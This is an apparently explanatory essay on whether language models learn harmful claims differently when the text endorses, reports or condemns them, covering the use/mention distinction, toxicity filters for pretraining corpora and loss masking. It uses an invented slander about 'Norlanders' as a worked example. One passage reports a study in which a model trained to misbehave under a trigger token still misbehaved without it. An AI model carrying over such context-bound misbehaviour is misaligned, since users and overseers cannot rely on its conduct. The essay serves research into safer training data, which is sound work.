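# Stance, Voice and Quotation: What Language Models Imitate from Harmful Text

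## Using, quoting, reporting and condemning harmful words

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting how human text continues. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and a fair amount of it is hateful, false or cruel. Bigots assert harmful words, reporters quote them, critics repeat them to answer them, novelists give them to villains, and columnists write them as jokes. Human readers seldom confuse the bigot with the reporter, but it is much less clear that a model will keep them apart. Does it imitate words that an author endorses more than words that an author only reports or condemns? If someone surrounds a harmful passage with criticism before training, does the model learn something different from it?

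People who assemble training data need to know whether the text around harmful words changes what a model learns from them. If it makes no difference, a history of propaganda is about as risky to train on as the propaganda itself, and removing every passage that contains harmful words starts to look sensible. If it makes a large difference, removing the history is wasteful and perhaps a mistake, since the history would also train the model on objections to the propaganda.

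The sentence "Norlanders are thieves," about an invented people, is enough to compare the cases. It appears below in five frames. A frame is the surrounding words from which a reader can tell how to take a passage.

- A hostile first-person post: I've lived next to them for ten years and I'm done being polite. Norlanders are thieves.
- A news report: At Tuesday's rally Councillor Hale told supporters, "Norlanders are thieves." Several people walked out.
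- A rebuttal: The charge that Norlanders are thieves goes back to one bad winter, and their conviction rate since then has matched everyone else's.
- A novel: "Norlanders are thieves," said Captain Vorse, and he locked the granary with the family still inside.
- A satirical column: Norlanders are thieves. One of them has already made off with my parking space, my seat on the tram and, after a lovely wedding, my cousin.

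### Use and mention

For cases like these, philosophers of language use a standard distinction between using words to say something and mentioning them, which means talking about the words or about someone's saying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example of "Jim went to Paris", which uses a name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name and concerns only its spelling.

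In *Mathematical Logic*, the logician W. V. Quine describes quotation as the device for mentioning a particular expression, and says that a quotation "figures as a single irreducible word." Quine illustrates the idea with Cicero, whom English writers also call Tully. A true sentence about the man should stay true under either name. But "'Cicero' contains six letters" becomes false if we replace "Cicero" with "Tully", because the sentence is about the name. Quine even says that the name inside the quotation marks has no more bearing on the statement than the verb "let" has inside the word "letters".

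On this account, the news report contains a long name for something Hale said, and no part of that name is about Norlanders. The poster uses the words, while the reporter only mentions them. The distinction works well here, but it doesn't fit all the ways reporters pass on what someone said.

Direct quotation, as in the news report, reproduces a speaker's words. Indirect quotation keeps only the content, as in "Hale said that Norlanders are thieves." Hale may have used different words, and "thieves" has its ordinary meaning in the reporter's own sentence. Mixed quotation combines the two, as in "Hale said that Norlanders 'are thieves.'" The philosopher Donald Davidson observed that the reporter both uses the quoted words to state Hale's claim and mentions them to record Hale's wording. Newspapers often use mixed quotation, and it refutes the idea that a quotation is one long name. If it were,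 the sentence would have the same grammar as "Hale said that Norlanders Ted," which is ungrammatical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody defends that idea any longer.

Scare quotes distance the writer from a word without attributing it to anyone. In 'The "thieves" next door brought us soup again', the writer plainly does not believe that the neighbours steal.

Quotation marks are also optional. Speech has no obvious equivalent, and print can use italics or indentation instead. The philosopher Paul Saka, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Quotation*, says the difference between use and mention depends on the speaker's intentions. Quotation marks are a matter of grammar, and a speaker can mention a word without them.

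People who answer hateful or false speech online in order to refute it, a practice called counter-speech, often repeat the original claim without quotation marks. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (NLP is natural language processing), compared 1,826 pairs, each consisting of a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. The longest run of text that statement and reply had in common averaged 3.44 words. One reply calls the claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy inaccurate, and takes the phrase about gene therapy straight from the post it answers, without quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues count such repeated phrases as mentions, and found that language models often mistook them for uses.

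By Quine's standard, though, this is an odd sort of mention. The critic could instead write "the charge that people from Norland steal" and her rebuttal would be just as true, so she is rejecting a claim, stated in words with their ordinary meanings, rather than talking about the words themselves.

The novel and the column pose different problems. Captain Vorse's line is in quotation marks even though no real person said it. The columnist's line isn't quoted, and on its own it is the same bare assertion as the bigot's. Only the part about the cousin shows that the columnist is echoing other people's opinion to mock it.

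### Voice and stance

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles that the word "speaker" combines. The animator is the person whose voice produces the utterance. The author chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say." In an ordinary remark one person fills all three roles, and Goffman thought the same was typical of lectures. But a clerk who reads out a witness's deposition is only its animator. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives the example of a press secretary who voices words that a speechwriter composed and for which the head of state is responsible.

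Writing has no voice in the literal sense, so the nearest thing to an animator is whoever puts the words on the page. With that adjustment, the five frames come apart like this:

| Frame | Who puts the accusation on the page | Who composed it | Whose position it expresses | Attitude of the text's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile post | The poster | The poster | The poster's | Endorses it |
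| News report | The reporter | Hale | Hale's | Neutral, at least on the surface |
| Rebuttal | The critic | Nobody in particular | That of anyone who makes the charge | Condemns it |
| Novel | The novelist | The novelist | Captain Vorse's, and he does not exist | Condemns it, to judge by the granary |
| Satirical column | The columnist | The columnist | That of the people the columnist mocks | Condemns it |

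Two simpler ideas, voice and stance, cover most of what matters here. Voice is who a passage presents as speaking, which may be the text's author, a quoted person, a character or, with a chatbot, the assistant. Stance is the author's attitude to the content, which may be endorsing, neutral or condemning.

A writer can quote a harmful statement to endorse it or to condemn it, so quotation marks alone don't show disapproval or indifference. One reporter can write, "At last a councillor has had the courage to say it: 'Norlanders are thieves.'" Another can write, "Hale disgraced her office on Tuesday when she said, 'Norlanders are thieves.'" Both reporters quote the same words, but the first endorses them and the second condemns them. A writer can also express the same stance in different voices, for example by making the accusation in the first person or by fondly quoting a grandfather who used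 to make it.

In conversation, people easily report someone's words and show what they think of them at the same time. In an exchange that *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses, a woman named Ann tells a story about something her husband Don said. Ann speaks the words, but Don composed them and is responsible for them. As she repeats them, she shows her listeners what she thinks of his having said them.

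Even the word "I" is a poor guide to what a writer believes. Suppose a reformed bigot writes, "For twenty years I told anyone who would listen that Norlanders are thieves." The writer is the person who made the accusation, but no longer holds that view. Goffman made the general point that the "I" in a story about long ago is a figure in the story, connected to the teller only by biography. He also observed that someone who has heard "shut the window" once too often may mock the request by repeating it in a strident pitch, and everyone present understands that the words are not hers. A transcript would lose the pitch, so a reader, or a language model learning from the text, would have to work out the mockery from whatever else was on the page.

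### Whether quotation removes the offence

All of this assumes that mentioning a harmful word does less harm than using it. Philosophers have disputed this assumption about slurs for more than a decade.

Hom (2008) argues that slurs offend because of what they mean. On his theory, to apply a slur to people is to say that they deserve a bad moral verdict for belonging to their group. Anderson and Lepore (2013) reject this theory and all others that locate the offence in a slur's content. They argue that quotation suspends a word's meaning, since someone who remarks that "thief" has five letters accuses nobody. A slur can still offend inside quotation marks, so they conclude that the offence must come from something other than meaning. They propose that slurs are prohibited words, and that anyone who utters one violates the prohibition, with or without quotation marks.

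Defenders of content-based theories reply that a word can bring its meaning to mind even when a speaker only mentions it, as when someone reads out a crossword clue about "cancer" on a hospital ward. On this view, a speaker who quotes a slur doesn't say anything derogatory, but the listener may still think of its derogatory meaning. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) takes the objection to these theories further, arguing that a quoted slur keeps its meaning and that the person quoting it does not direct attention to the people it refers to. The article also separates affective offence, the emotional jolt of meeting the word, from moral offence, which requires somebody to have used the word to refer to people. A direct quotation can produce both, since readers of a report may flinch at the word and also object to the politician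 who said it, without blaming the reporter.

Experiments have measured how offensive slurs remain when they are reported. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, found that an indirect report makes a slur less offensive but not inoffensive. They counted the result against prohibition. A simple ban on the word does not explain the drop, because the person reporting the slur utters it just as the original speaker did. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2023), in *Slurs in quarantine*, compared Italian slurs with ordinary insults in plain assertions and in direct, mixed and indirect quotation. Every kind of report lowered the perceived offensiveness, but none removed it. Slurs, unlike insults, were also perceived as more offensive in indirect than in direct speech. They hypothesise that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur,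 and that an indirect report lacks this signal.

Lepore has since abandoned prohibition himself. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue that a slur offends because of its written or spoken form, to which history has attached a loose cluster of ugly associations. Their example is "mudblood", the insult in the Harry Potter novels for wizards whose parents were not wizards. "Hermione is not a mudblood" still offends, and so does "'Mudblood' has eight letters." Even expressions that are not slurs can offend in this way. An instructor caused outrage by pronouncing a common Mandarin filler word that sounds like an English slur, although he had explained the word beforehand. Krispy Kreme withdrew an Australian advertisement in which doughnuts replaced the letter "o" in "congratulations", making part of the word resemble a slur. Neither the instructor nor the company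 had used or mentioned a slur, so the reactions cannot be explained by a slur's meaning or by a ban on the word. Stojnić and Lepore add that a writer can also make a slur less offensive without changing its meaning, by replacing some of its letters with asterisks.

In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony argues that a form gives offence because people recognise it as a form of a particular word. In her view, this explains how speakers learn slurs, and what happens when they mishear or mispronounce them, better than the opposing account does. The dispute is unresolved.

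The form-based view is the troubling one for language models, because if associations attach to strings of letters, a frame can never remove them completely. The Norlander sentence is a milder test than a slur, however, because "thief" is an ordinary word that can fairly be applied to people who steal. The injury lies in the claim that a whole people steals. When nobody is asserting that claim, an association between the people's name and a crime still remains, and the experiments with Italian speakers give some reason to think that this remainder is smaller than the original injury but not zero. Those experiments measured how offensive people found a phrase, though, not whether a computer program learns to repeat a claim.

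### Training, and the two hypotheses

Human listeners interpret a quotation using a lifetime of experience, while a language model relies on its training, which comes in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training reduces the loss, a number that is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text is "Norlanders are thieves" and "thieves" is a single token. If the model gave "thieves" a probability of one half, the loss there is about 0.7. If the probability was one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "thieves" a little more probable in that spot.

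Developers often use better data for the last part of pretraining, and call this midtraining. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training, much of which is fine-tuning, comes later and turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, a model answers users in a fairly constant character, called the assistant persona.

A model can learn to reproduce the claim that Norlanders are thieves without endorsing it. Endorsement here means a model's tendency to assert or act on content in its own default voice. A model that has learned from the news coverage should complete "Councillor Hale told the rally that Norlanders are" with "thieves", because that is what Hale said. An assistant shows endorsement if it tells a user who asks what Norlanders are like that they steal, or if it marks down rental applications with Norlander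 names. A historian can likewise recite a dictator's slogans from memory without endorsing them. Pretraining does not directly teach this distinction, because "thieves" is just the next token to predict whether a bigot or a reporter wrote it.

The hypothesis to test is that stance still matters. A model trained on harmful content from authors who endorse it should become more inclined to assert that content as its own than a model trained on the same content from authors who report or condemn it. The rival hypothesis is that the model learns the words regardless of the frame. Every encounter with "Norlanders are thieves" would then strengthen the link between Norlanders and theft, while the surrounding words, which differ from one document to the next, would have no lasting effect on how the model learns the claim.

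To distinguish the two hypotheses, one could fine-tune five copies of a model, each on many documents in a single frame, and then ask all five, with no frame in the question, what Norlanders are like. If stance matters, the copy trained on hostile posts will slander the Norlanders, and the copy trained on rebuttals will not and may even defend them. If only the words matter, all five will slander them to about the same degree. The result could well fall in between, with a critical frame weakening the effect but not eliminating it. The copy trained on the novel might also learn from Captain Vorse that villains say such things about Norlanders, and say them only when writing a villain, which neither hypothesis predicts.

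The comparison is hard to run fairly. The accusation has to appear equally often in every set, and the documents have to be of similar length. Rebuttals also tend to include facts, such as the Norlanders' conviction rate. A copy that trained on rebuttals and then spoke well of the Norlanders might have learned the critic's attitude or just the statistics.

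## How corpora and filters treat quoted and countered hate speech

A researcher running the comparison of five Norlander-trained copies would choose every document. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far too many to choose by hand, so developers leave most of the selection to software. The harmful words that appear in a model's training data, and the frames they appear in, depend a good deal on what that software removes.

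### From web page to training text

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from Swiss public institutions, describes one such filter in enough detail to trace how it processes a page.

The developers trained their toxicity filter on a public collection of texts, each scored for violence or abuse and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. Toxic examples were scarce, so they counted any text with a total score above zero as toxic, and they trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. An existing language model converted each text into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a small neural network, one for each of nine languages, learned to turn those numbers into a toxicity score. The developers then scored the pages of two huge public collections of web text, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages,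 and dropped the 5% of pages with the highest scores in each language.

The procedure gives each page a single number, so it doesn't record who is speaking or what the author thinks. The report on Councillor Hale and the hostile post about Norlanders would get different scores only if the small network had happened to learn the difference from its examples, which were not labelled for stance. The 5% cut also removes the same share of pages in every language, however much of the web in that language is abusive.

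The developers did not run the toxicity filter on code, mathematics or two collections that another classifier had already selected for educational value. An English history of propaganda that reads like a textbook could therefore enter the training data without a toxicity score, while a blogger's angry rebuttal of the same propaganda would have to be scored. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project built its October 2026 models by training the 2025 ones further, so the newer models still build on data shaped by the first filter.

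*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight ways of selecting training text. Some teams discard text that contains any word on a list, some block whole websites, and some keep only pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage. Developers can also have a model rewrite a harmful page so that its content appears inside an explanation or a criticism. The reports for ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any filter for harmful content. Outsiders can check what happened to quoted hate speech in only a handful of corpora.

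*Dolma* (2024) documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens and its hate speech filter. The filter was trained on forum comments that people had tagged as threats, insults or identity hate, and these are much shorter than most web pages. Its scores for Reddit comments clustered near 0 and 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would remove much the same text. If such a filter were deleting rebuttals of hate speech, moving the threshold would do little to help, because a wrongly flagged rebuttal would usually score close to 1.

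### Tests on rebuttals

Hate-speech detectors had a reputation for penalising the wrong people well before anyone used them to clean training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. One complained that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and that the system would pick it up. *HateCheck* therefore includes 173 short texts that quote a hateful statement to denounce it, on the pattern of "Statements like 'Norlanders are scum' are deeply hurtful", with real groups in place of the Norlanders. Another 141 denounce hate without quoting a whole sentence, for example by telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting.

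Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, correctly passed 15.6% of the denouncements that quoted hate speech and 18.4% of the others. It flagged 95.7% of plain statements that a group is disgusting or vile. Two classifiers that the researchers trained passed between 27% and 33% of the denouncements. A fourth system, SiftNinja, passed about 80% because it flagged almost nothing, and it missed all 140 statements that a group is disgusting or vile. These results matter for training data because, as Stranisci and Hardmeier note, the developers of Google's Gemini and DeepMind's Gopher also used Perspective.

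Language models soon did better than this. Gligorić and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2023 models on their pairs of harmful statements and rebuttals. GPT-4 mistook the mention for a use in 20.0% of rebuttals to hate and 23.4% of rebuttals to misinformation. They then asked the models, as a moderator would, whether the text itself was hateful or misinforming. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals on which it had confused use and mention, and 4.5% of the rest. This is consistent with the confusion causing the false flags, although confusing wording in a rebuttal could also cause both mistakes.

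In their error analysis, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of the rebuttals to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that did not. For rebuttals to hate speech the gap was wider, 28.6% against 7.2%, but judging by the percentages, only seven of these contained quotation marks, too few to be reliable. The gap probably arises because people quote the worst parts word for word. Human readers in the Italian experiments, by contrast, found slurs less offensive when quoted. GPT-4 was less likely to flag rebuttals that used disapproving words such as "fake", "lying" or "misleading" than rebuttals that calmly explained how mRNA works.

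Gligorić and colleagues reduced these errors by improving GPT-4's prompt. They defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful words does not make a text hateful, gave examples and asked the model to reason step by step. False alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% on rebuttals to hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% on rebuttals to misinformation. GPT-4 also caught slightly less of the truly harmful text, dropping from 80.0% to 77.6% of hateful statements and from 92.0% to 89.6% of misinformation.

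Later tests do not establish how much of the problem remains. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false alarms they sampled, depending on the service. For most services, neutral sentences that merely named a group made up a larger share. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case of this. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including a sentence that calls gay people awesome.

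Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a clean test of whether a system can tell using a slur from condemning it. They wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with the same slur in both. One sentence aims the slur at a woman, and the other says that calling a woman this is wrong. A system gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both sentences correctly. The best simple classifier got 82% of the pairs right. A frontier language model got all 416 items in the full test right, including these pairs, but it had worked on the paper and knew how the test was built. Its score shows that a perfect result is possible, but is weak evidence of how a model would do without that knowledge.

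Some evidence suggests that prompting is not a general solution. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, collected the verdicts of eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. No system reliably matched the judgement of community members. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. However, the models were mostly from 2024, and a reclaimed slur is harder to recognise than a quoted one, since the words around it may not show who is speaking. A definition of mention helps when the rebuttal itself contains evidence that the words are being quoted, as in Gligorić's study.

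I would guess that the best models of late 2026 seldom confuse a critic with a bigot.

 That matters less than it might, because the programs that clean whole corpora are far smaller and cheaper than those models.

### Pages that discuss harm and pages that promote it

A filter that uses a yes-or-no toxicity label may remove a medical article on suicide prevention along with a page that encourages suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses three labels instead. A safe page has nothing to do with the harms. A topical page discusses a harm without promoting it, as a news story about a riot or an academic study of a conspiracy theory does. A toxic page promotes the harm. The Microsoft researchers put these definitions in a long prompt and had GPT-4o label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl (a public archive of the raw web), C4 and FineWeb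 (both cleaned-up selections from Common Crawl).

| Collection | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by six to one in the raw Common Crawl archive and by nearly twelve to one in FineWeb. Much of the difference comes from filters that don't target hate. C4 and FineWeb leave out many low-quality pages, such as shopping sites, so news, law and health make up more of what remains. The word lists used to filter C4 and FineWeb contributed less to the difference. The share of toxic sexual pages fell from 2.2% in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4, but the share of toxic hate pages did not fall.

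The 5% quota in *Apertus* looks large next to these figures. Toxic pages of every kind make up 3.9% of FineWeb, and toxic hate and violence pages make up 0.3%. Even if a filter ranked every page perfectly, removing 5% would mean removing some pages that GPT-4o did not label toxic, most likely topical pages about hate.

The three-way labels also have trouble with quotation. GPT-4o was tested on 491 pages that two specialists had labelled by hand. More than a quarter of the pages it labelled toxic for hate and violence were not toxic, and it missed about four in ten of the pages that were. Mendu and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call reporting pages, which relay one party's hateful statement about another without justifying or promoting it. They also trained a small model, HarmFormer, to reproduce GPT-4o's labels. It did worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.59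 (the share of its toxic labels that were right) and a recall of 0.44 (the share of toxic pages that it found). Most of its false alarms across all harms were also reporting pages.

This mistake is easy to make with news writing. A reporter normally names the speaker, gives the words and leaves the judgement to the reader, so a straight report of Hale's speech has none of the words like "false" or "lie" that made rebuttals safer in the GPT-4 tests. An editor can also paraphrase a slur, mask some of its letters or print it in full, and that choice can determine whether a filter that reacts to vocabulary keeps the story in the corpus.

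### What the filters leave behind

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The filters are two word lists, the Dolma classifier and a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. All seven judged Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or origin. The guardrails agreed most with the word list of sexual vocabulary, which flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people.

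Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Those numbers overstate the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two annotators are also a small panel. The sentences test mentions of identity rather than quotation, but one of the annotators' reasons for keeping a sentence was that it gave first-person testimony about hate, the kind of text that repeats hateful words to complain about them.

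All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that one of the guardrails marked as toxic or demeaning. One sentence that no filter flagged claims that the Democratic party is using asylum as a guise to bring in masses of foreigners for its voter drive. All three guardrails classified it as unsafe, but the annotators counted sentences like it as political opinion worth keeping. The writer clearly endorses the accusation but uses no slur.

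Hartmann and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale. On a set of largely machine-written statements that demean a group without slurs or insults, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, Microsoft's service 63.9% and OpenAI's 33.2%. One of the statements ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

So a filter can make two mistakes that push in the same direction, since it can delete critics who repeat the hateful words and pass bigots who avoid them. Whether it tilts the corpus depends on the size of the two errors:

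endorsing-to-condemning ratio after filtering = ratio before × (share of endorsing documents missed ÷ share of condemning documents passed)

Suppose a corpus has 100 openly hostile posts about Norlanders, 100 polite insinuations about them and 100 rebuttals that quote the accusation. The table applies error rates from the tests above.

| Filter | Hostile posts left | Insinuations left | Rebuttals left | Endorsing documents per rebuttal |
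|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Perspective | 4 | 75 | 16 | about 5 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 20 | 20 | 91 | about 0.4 |
| GPT-4, use–mention prompt | 22 | 22 | 98 | about 0.5 |

Perspective removes two thirds of the documents and leaves the corpus tilted further toward endorsement. GPT-4 with the plain prompt shifts the corpus toward rebuttals, because it removes more of the endorsing documents (160 against Perspective's 121) and keeps nearly all the rebuttals. The use–mention prompt keeps seven more rebuttals but also slightly more hate, so the ratio stays about the same. The GPT-4 rows probably overstate how well it filters, because the hateful statements in that test were often blunt, and I have assumed that insinuations are just as easy to catch. All the rates come from short texts, and a long page gives a filter more context but also more chances to find a bad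 word.

The real web has more discussion of hate relative to advocacy than this invented corpus does. If Perspective flagged topical pages in FineWeb as often as it flags the quoted denouncements in HateCheck, and toxic pages were half blunt and half subtle, the filtered data would still contain between four and five topical pages about hate and violence for every toxic one. Many topical pages never quote a hateful sentence, so Perspective would probably flag them less often than this. A crude filter is therefore unlikely to leave a model with more advocacy of hate than discussion of it.

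Encyclopedia articles and calm analyses would mostly get through the filter, as would critics who describe an accusation in mild words. Documents that repeat a hateful sentence and immediately object to it are the most likely to be removed. "Norlanders are thieves" would then reach the model less often with an objection attached, while politer versions of the claim, written by people who believe it, would mostly remain.

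## What next-word training does with a quotation

Whatever text survives the filters reaches the model one token at a time. For each document, pretraining reduces the loss, which Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write as a sum over tokens:

L = Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it after processing the tokens before it. Every token adds one term with the same weight, so in the report on Councillor Hale's speech, each token of "Norlanders are thieves" counts as much as each token of "Several people walked out." Quotation marks are tokens to predict like any others, and the formula has no term for who is speaking or whether the author agrees.

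This seems to favour the hypothesis that a model learns the words regardless of the frame. But p is a conditional probability. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a conditional distribution over next tokens given contexts, and the frame is part of the context. A good predictor gives "thieves" a high probability after "Councillor Hale told supporters, 'Norlanders are" and a low one after "Most of the valley's Norlanders are". Learning the first probability need not change the second, provided the model can infer from the preceding text what kind of document it is in.

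### A worked example

Suppose 100 documents contain the words "Norlanders are". Ten are hostile posts and thirty are reports or rebuttals. In each of these forty, the next word is "thieves" with probability 0.9. In the other sixty, which are neutral, the probability is 0.01. The table gives the probability of "thieves" that different models would assign in a neutral document.

| Model | All 100 documents | Without the 30 reports and rebuttals |
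|---|---|---|
| Reads frames perfectly | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ignores frames | 0.366 | 0.137 |
| Mixes in 10% of the frame-blind answer | 0.046 | 0.023 |

The best prediction for a model that ignores frames is the average over all the documents, (40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.01) ÷ 100 = 0.366. Removing the reports and rebuttals lowers that average to (10 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.01) ÷ 70 = 0.137. The model in the last row mostly accounts for frames, giving 90% weight to the rate in neutral documents and 10% to the frame-blind average. Its prediction is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.366, or about 0.046, so it slanders the Norlanders more than four times as often as the neutral documents do.

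The value of deleting the reports and rebuttals therefore depends on the size of this leak. If there is no leak, deletion has no benefit and removes thirty documents from the training data, some of which object to the accusation. If the leak is 10% and stays that size afterwards, deletion halves the slander in neutral text.

Training reduces the leak, because a model that ignores frames predicts badly. If we count only whether the next word is "thieves", the average loss at that position is 0.657 for the frame-blind model, 0.181 for the model with the 10% leak, and 0.164 for the perfect model. The model with the leak has already made about 96% of the possible improvement, so the loss provides little pressure to remove the remaining leak. If the phrase is as rare as the name of a small people, training may well end before the leak is gone.

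### What widens the leak

Word order matters because a model predicts each token only from those before it. A rebuttal that begins "The charge that Norlanders are thieves" marks the claim as a charge before stating it. A memoir might instead begin a paragraph, "Norlanders are thieves. My uncle said so at every dinner, and he was wrong." The model learns to predict that first sentence from much the same context as in a bigot's post, because the attribution and the rejection come afterward. The satirical column has the same problem, since the joke about the parking space follows the accusation. So does the novel, where only an opening quotation mark precedes Captain Vorse's line and his name follows it.

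The later words still affect later predictions. A model trained on many such memoirs may become more likely to follow the accusation with a retraction. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about marks they attached to unreliable tokens. A model predicts a token before reading it, so a mark on the token can influence only later predictions.

Warning a model at the start of a document that its content is false does not fully prevent the model from learning that content. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning on documents that began by stating that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models easily recognised that the documents were false when asked, but training on them still strengthened the false beliefs. The warning weakened this effect only for egregious claims.

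Sometimes the frame around a quotation is missing altogether. Developers commonly join all their documents end to end and split the result into sequences of equal length, and a model predicting words in one sequence cannot use text from another. If a history book introduces a racist pamphlet before a split and reprints it after, the model learns to predict the pamphlet's text as if it stood alone.

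Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, analysed this loss of context with a toy process. The first token is a coin flip, and each later token copies it with a fixed probability above one half. A model trained on sequences without the first token predicts worse than one trained on whole sequences, even with unlimited data. The gap shrinks further along the sequence, and it shrinks fastest when later tokens copy the first one reliably. If the first token stands for the frame, a split that removes the introduction loses little when a critic keeps interrupting the pamphlet with objections, but a great deal when a historian introduces it once and then reprints ten pages.

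Ding and colleagues also argue that splitting documents across training sequences teaches a model to ignore context even when it is present, because the model has had to predict words without the text that explains them. They tested a way of grouping documents that splits only those too long for one sequence. Models trained this way, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 16.8% higher on tests of following the context. Longer training sequences also reduce the problem because they split fewer documents.

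Another cause is that a model uses the same parameters in every context. An adjustment that makes "thieves" more likely in a news report can make it slightly more likely elsewhere too. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine misbehaviour to one context. They invented a token, trained a model on documents describing AIs that misbehave only where that token appears, and then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice with the token in its instructions. On tests unrelated to the advice and without the token, the model still misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Misbehaviour was more frequent when the instructions resembled those used in training, even without the token.

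That experiment concerned an assistant's own conduct, so it doesn't give a figure for quotations, and the result did not hold reliably for a smaller and a larger model. It does show that a model can learn to distinguish between contexts and still carry behavior from one into another.

Repetition probably makes the leak worse. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* reports that earlier research identified the number of repetitions as one of the main drivers of memorisation. A quotation is the part of a story that stays the same from one newspaper to the next. If forty newspapers print Hale's sentence, the model trains on the same words forty times, while each critic objects in her own words. The objections may share an attitude, but the model sees no single wording of them as often as it sees the accusation. This argument is based on how training works, and showing how uneven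 the repetition is would require a count of quotations and rebuttals in a real corpus.

### Reading a passage without learning to write it

Developers can also change the loss itself. In loss masking, they multiply each token's term by a weight mᵢ, which is 0 for the tokens they want to protect and 1 for the rest:

L = Σᵢ −mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model still uses the masked tokens to predict the text that follows, but it is not trained to produce them. If a developer masks "thieves" in the thirty reports and rebuttals, the frame-blind average falls to 0.137, just as it does when the developer deletes those documents. With masking, though, the model still learns from everything else the reporters and critics wrote, including the objections and what they were objecting to.

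Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old model. They added an invented person's email signature to 100 messages in a collection of company email and fine-tuned the model on the collection. When they prompted the model with the person's name, it reproduced the signature in all 100 attempts. A model trained with the signature masked never reproduced it.

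In another test, 100 emails contained an odd three-word phrase and ended with a notice saying that the email had been modified. Given the phrase, the model produced the notice 75% of the time after ordinary training and 89% of the time when the phrase was masked during training. The ordinary model also wrote the phrase unprompted in 6% of its outputs, while the masked model never did. Masking kept the model from writing the phrase but still let it use the phrase as a cue.

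Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) applied masking to abusive text in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They resumed pretraining a one-billion-parameter model near the end of its run and mixed in Reddit documents that Dolma's toxicity filter had rejected. One version trained normally on all the text. Another trained with the loss masked on every sentence that a classifier scored as possibly or definitely toxic.

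The normally trained version wrote much more toxic text than the others, including the masked version. Yet the masked version's internal representations were better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, even compared with the version trained on the toxic sentences in full. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not bring this improvement, so it depended on having the toxic sentences in the input. Masking is also better than deletion for rebuttals that classifiers wrongly flag, because the flagged sentences stay in the model's input.

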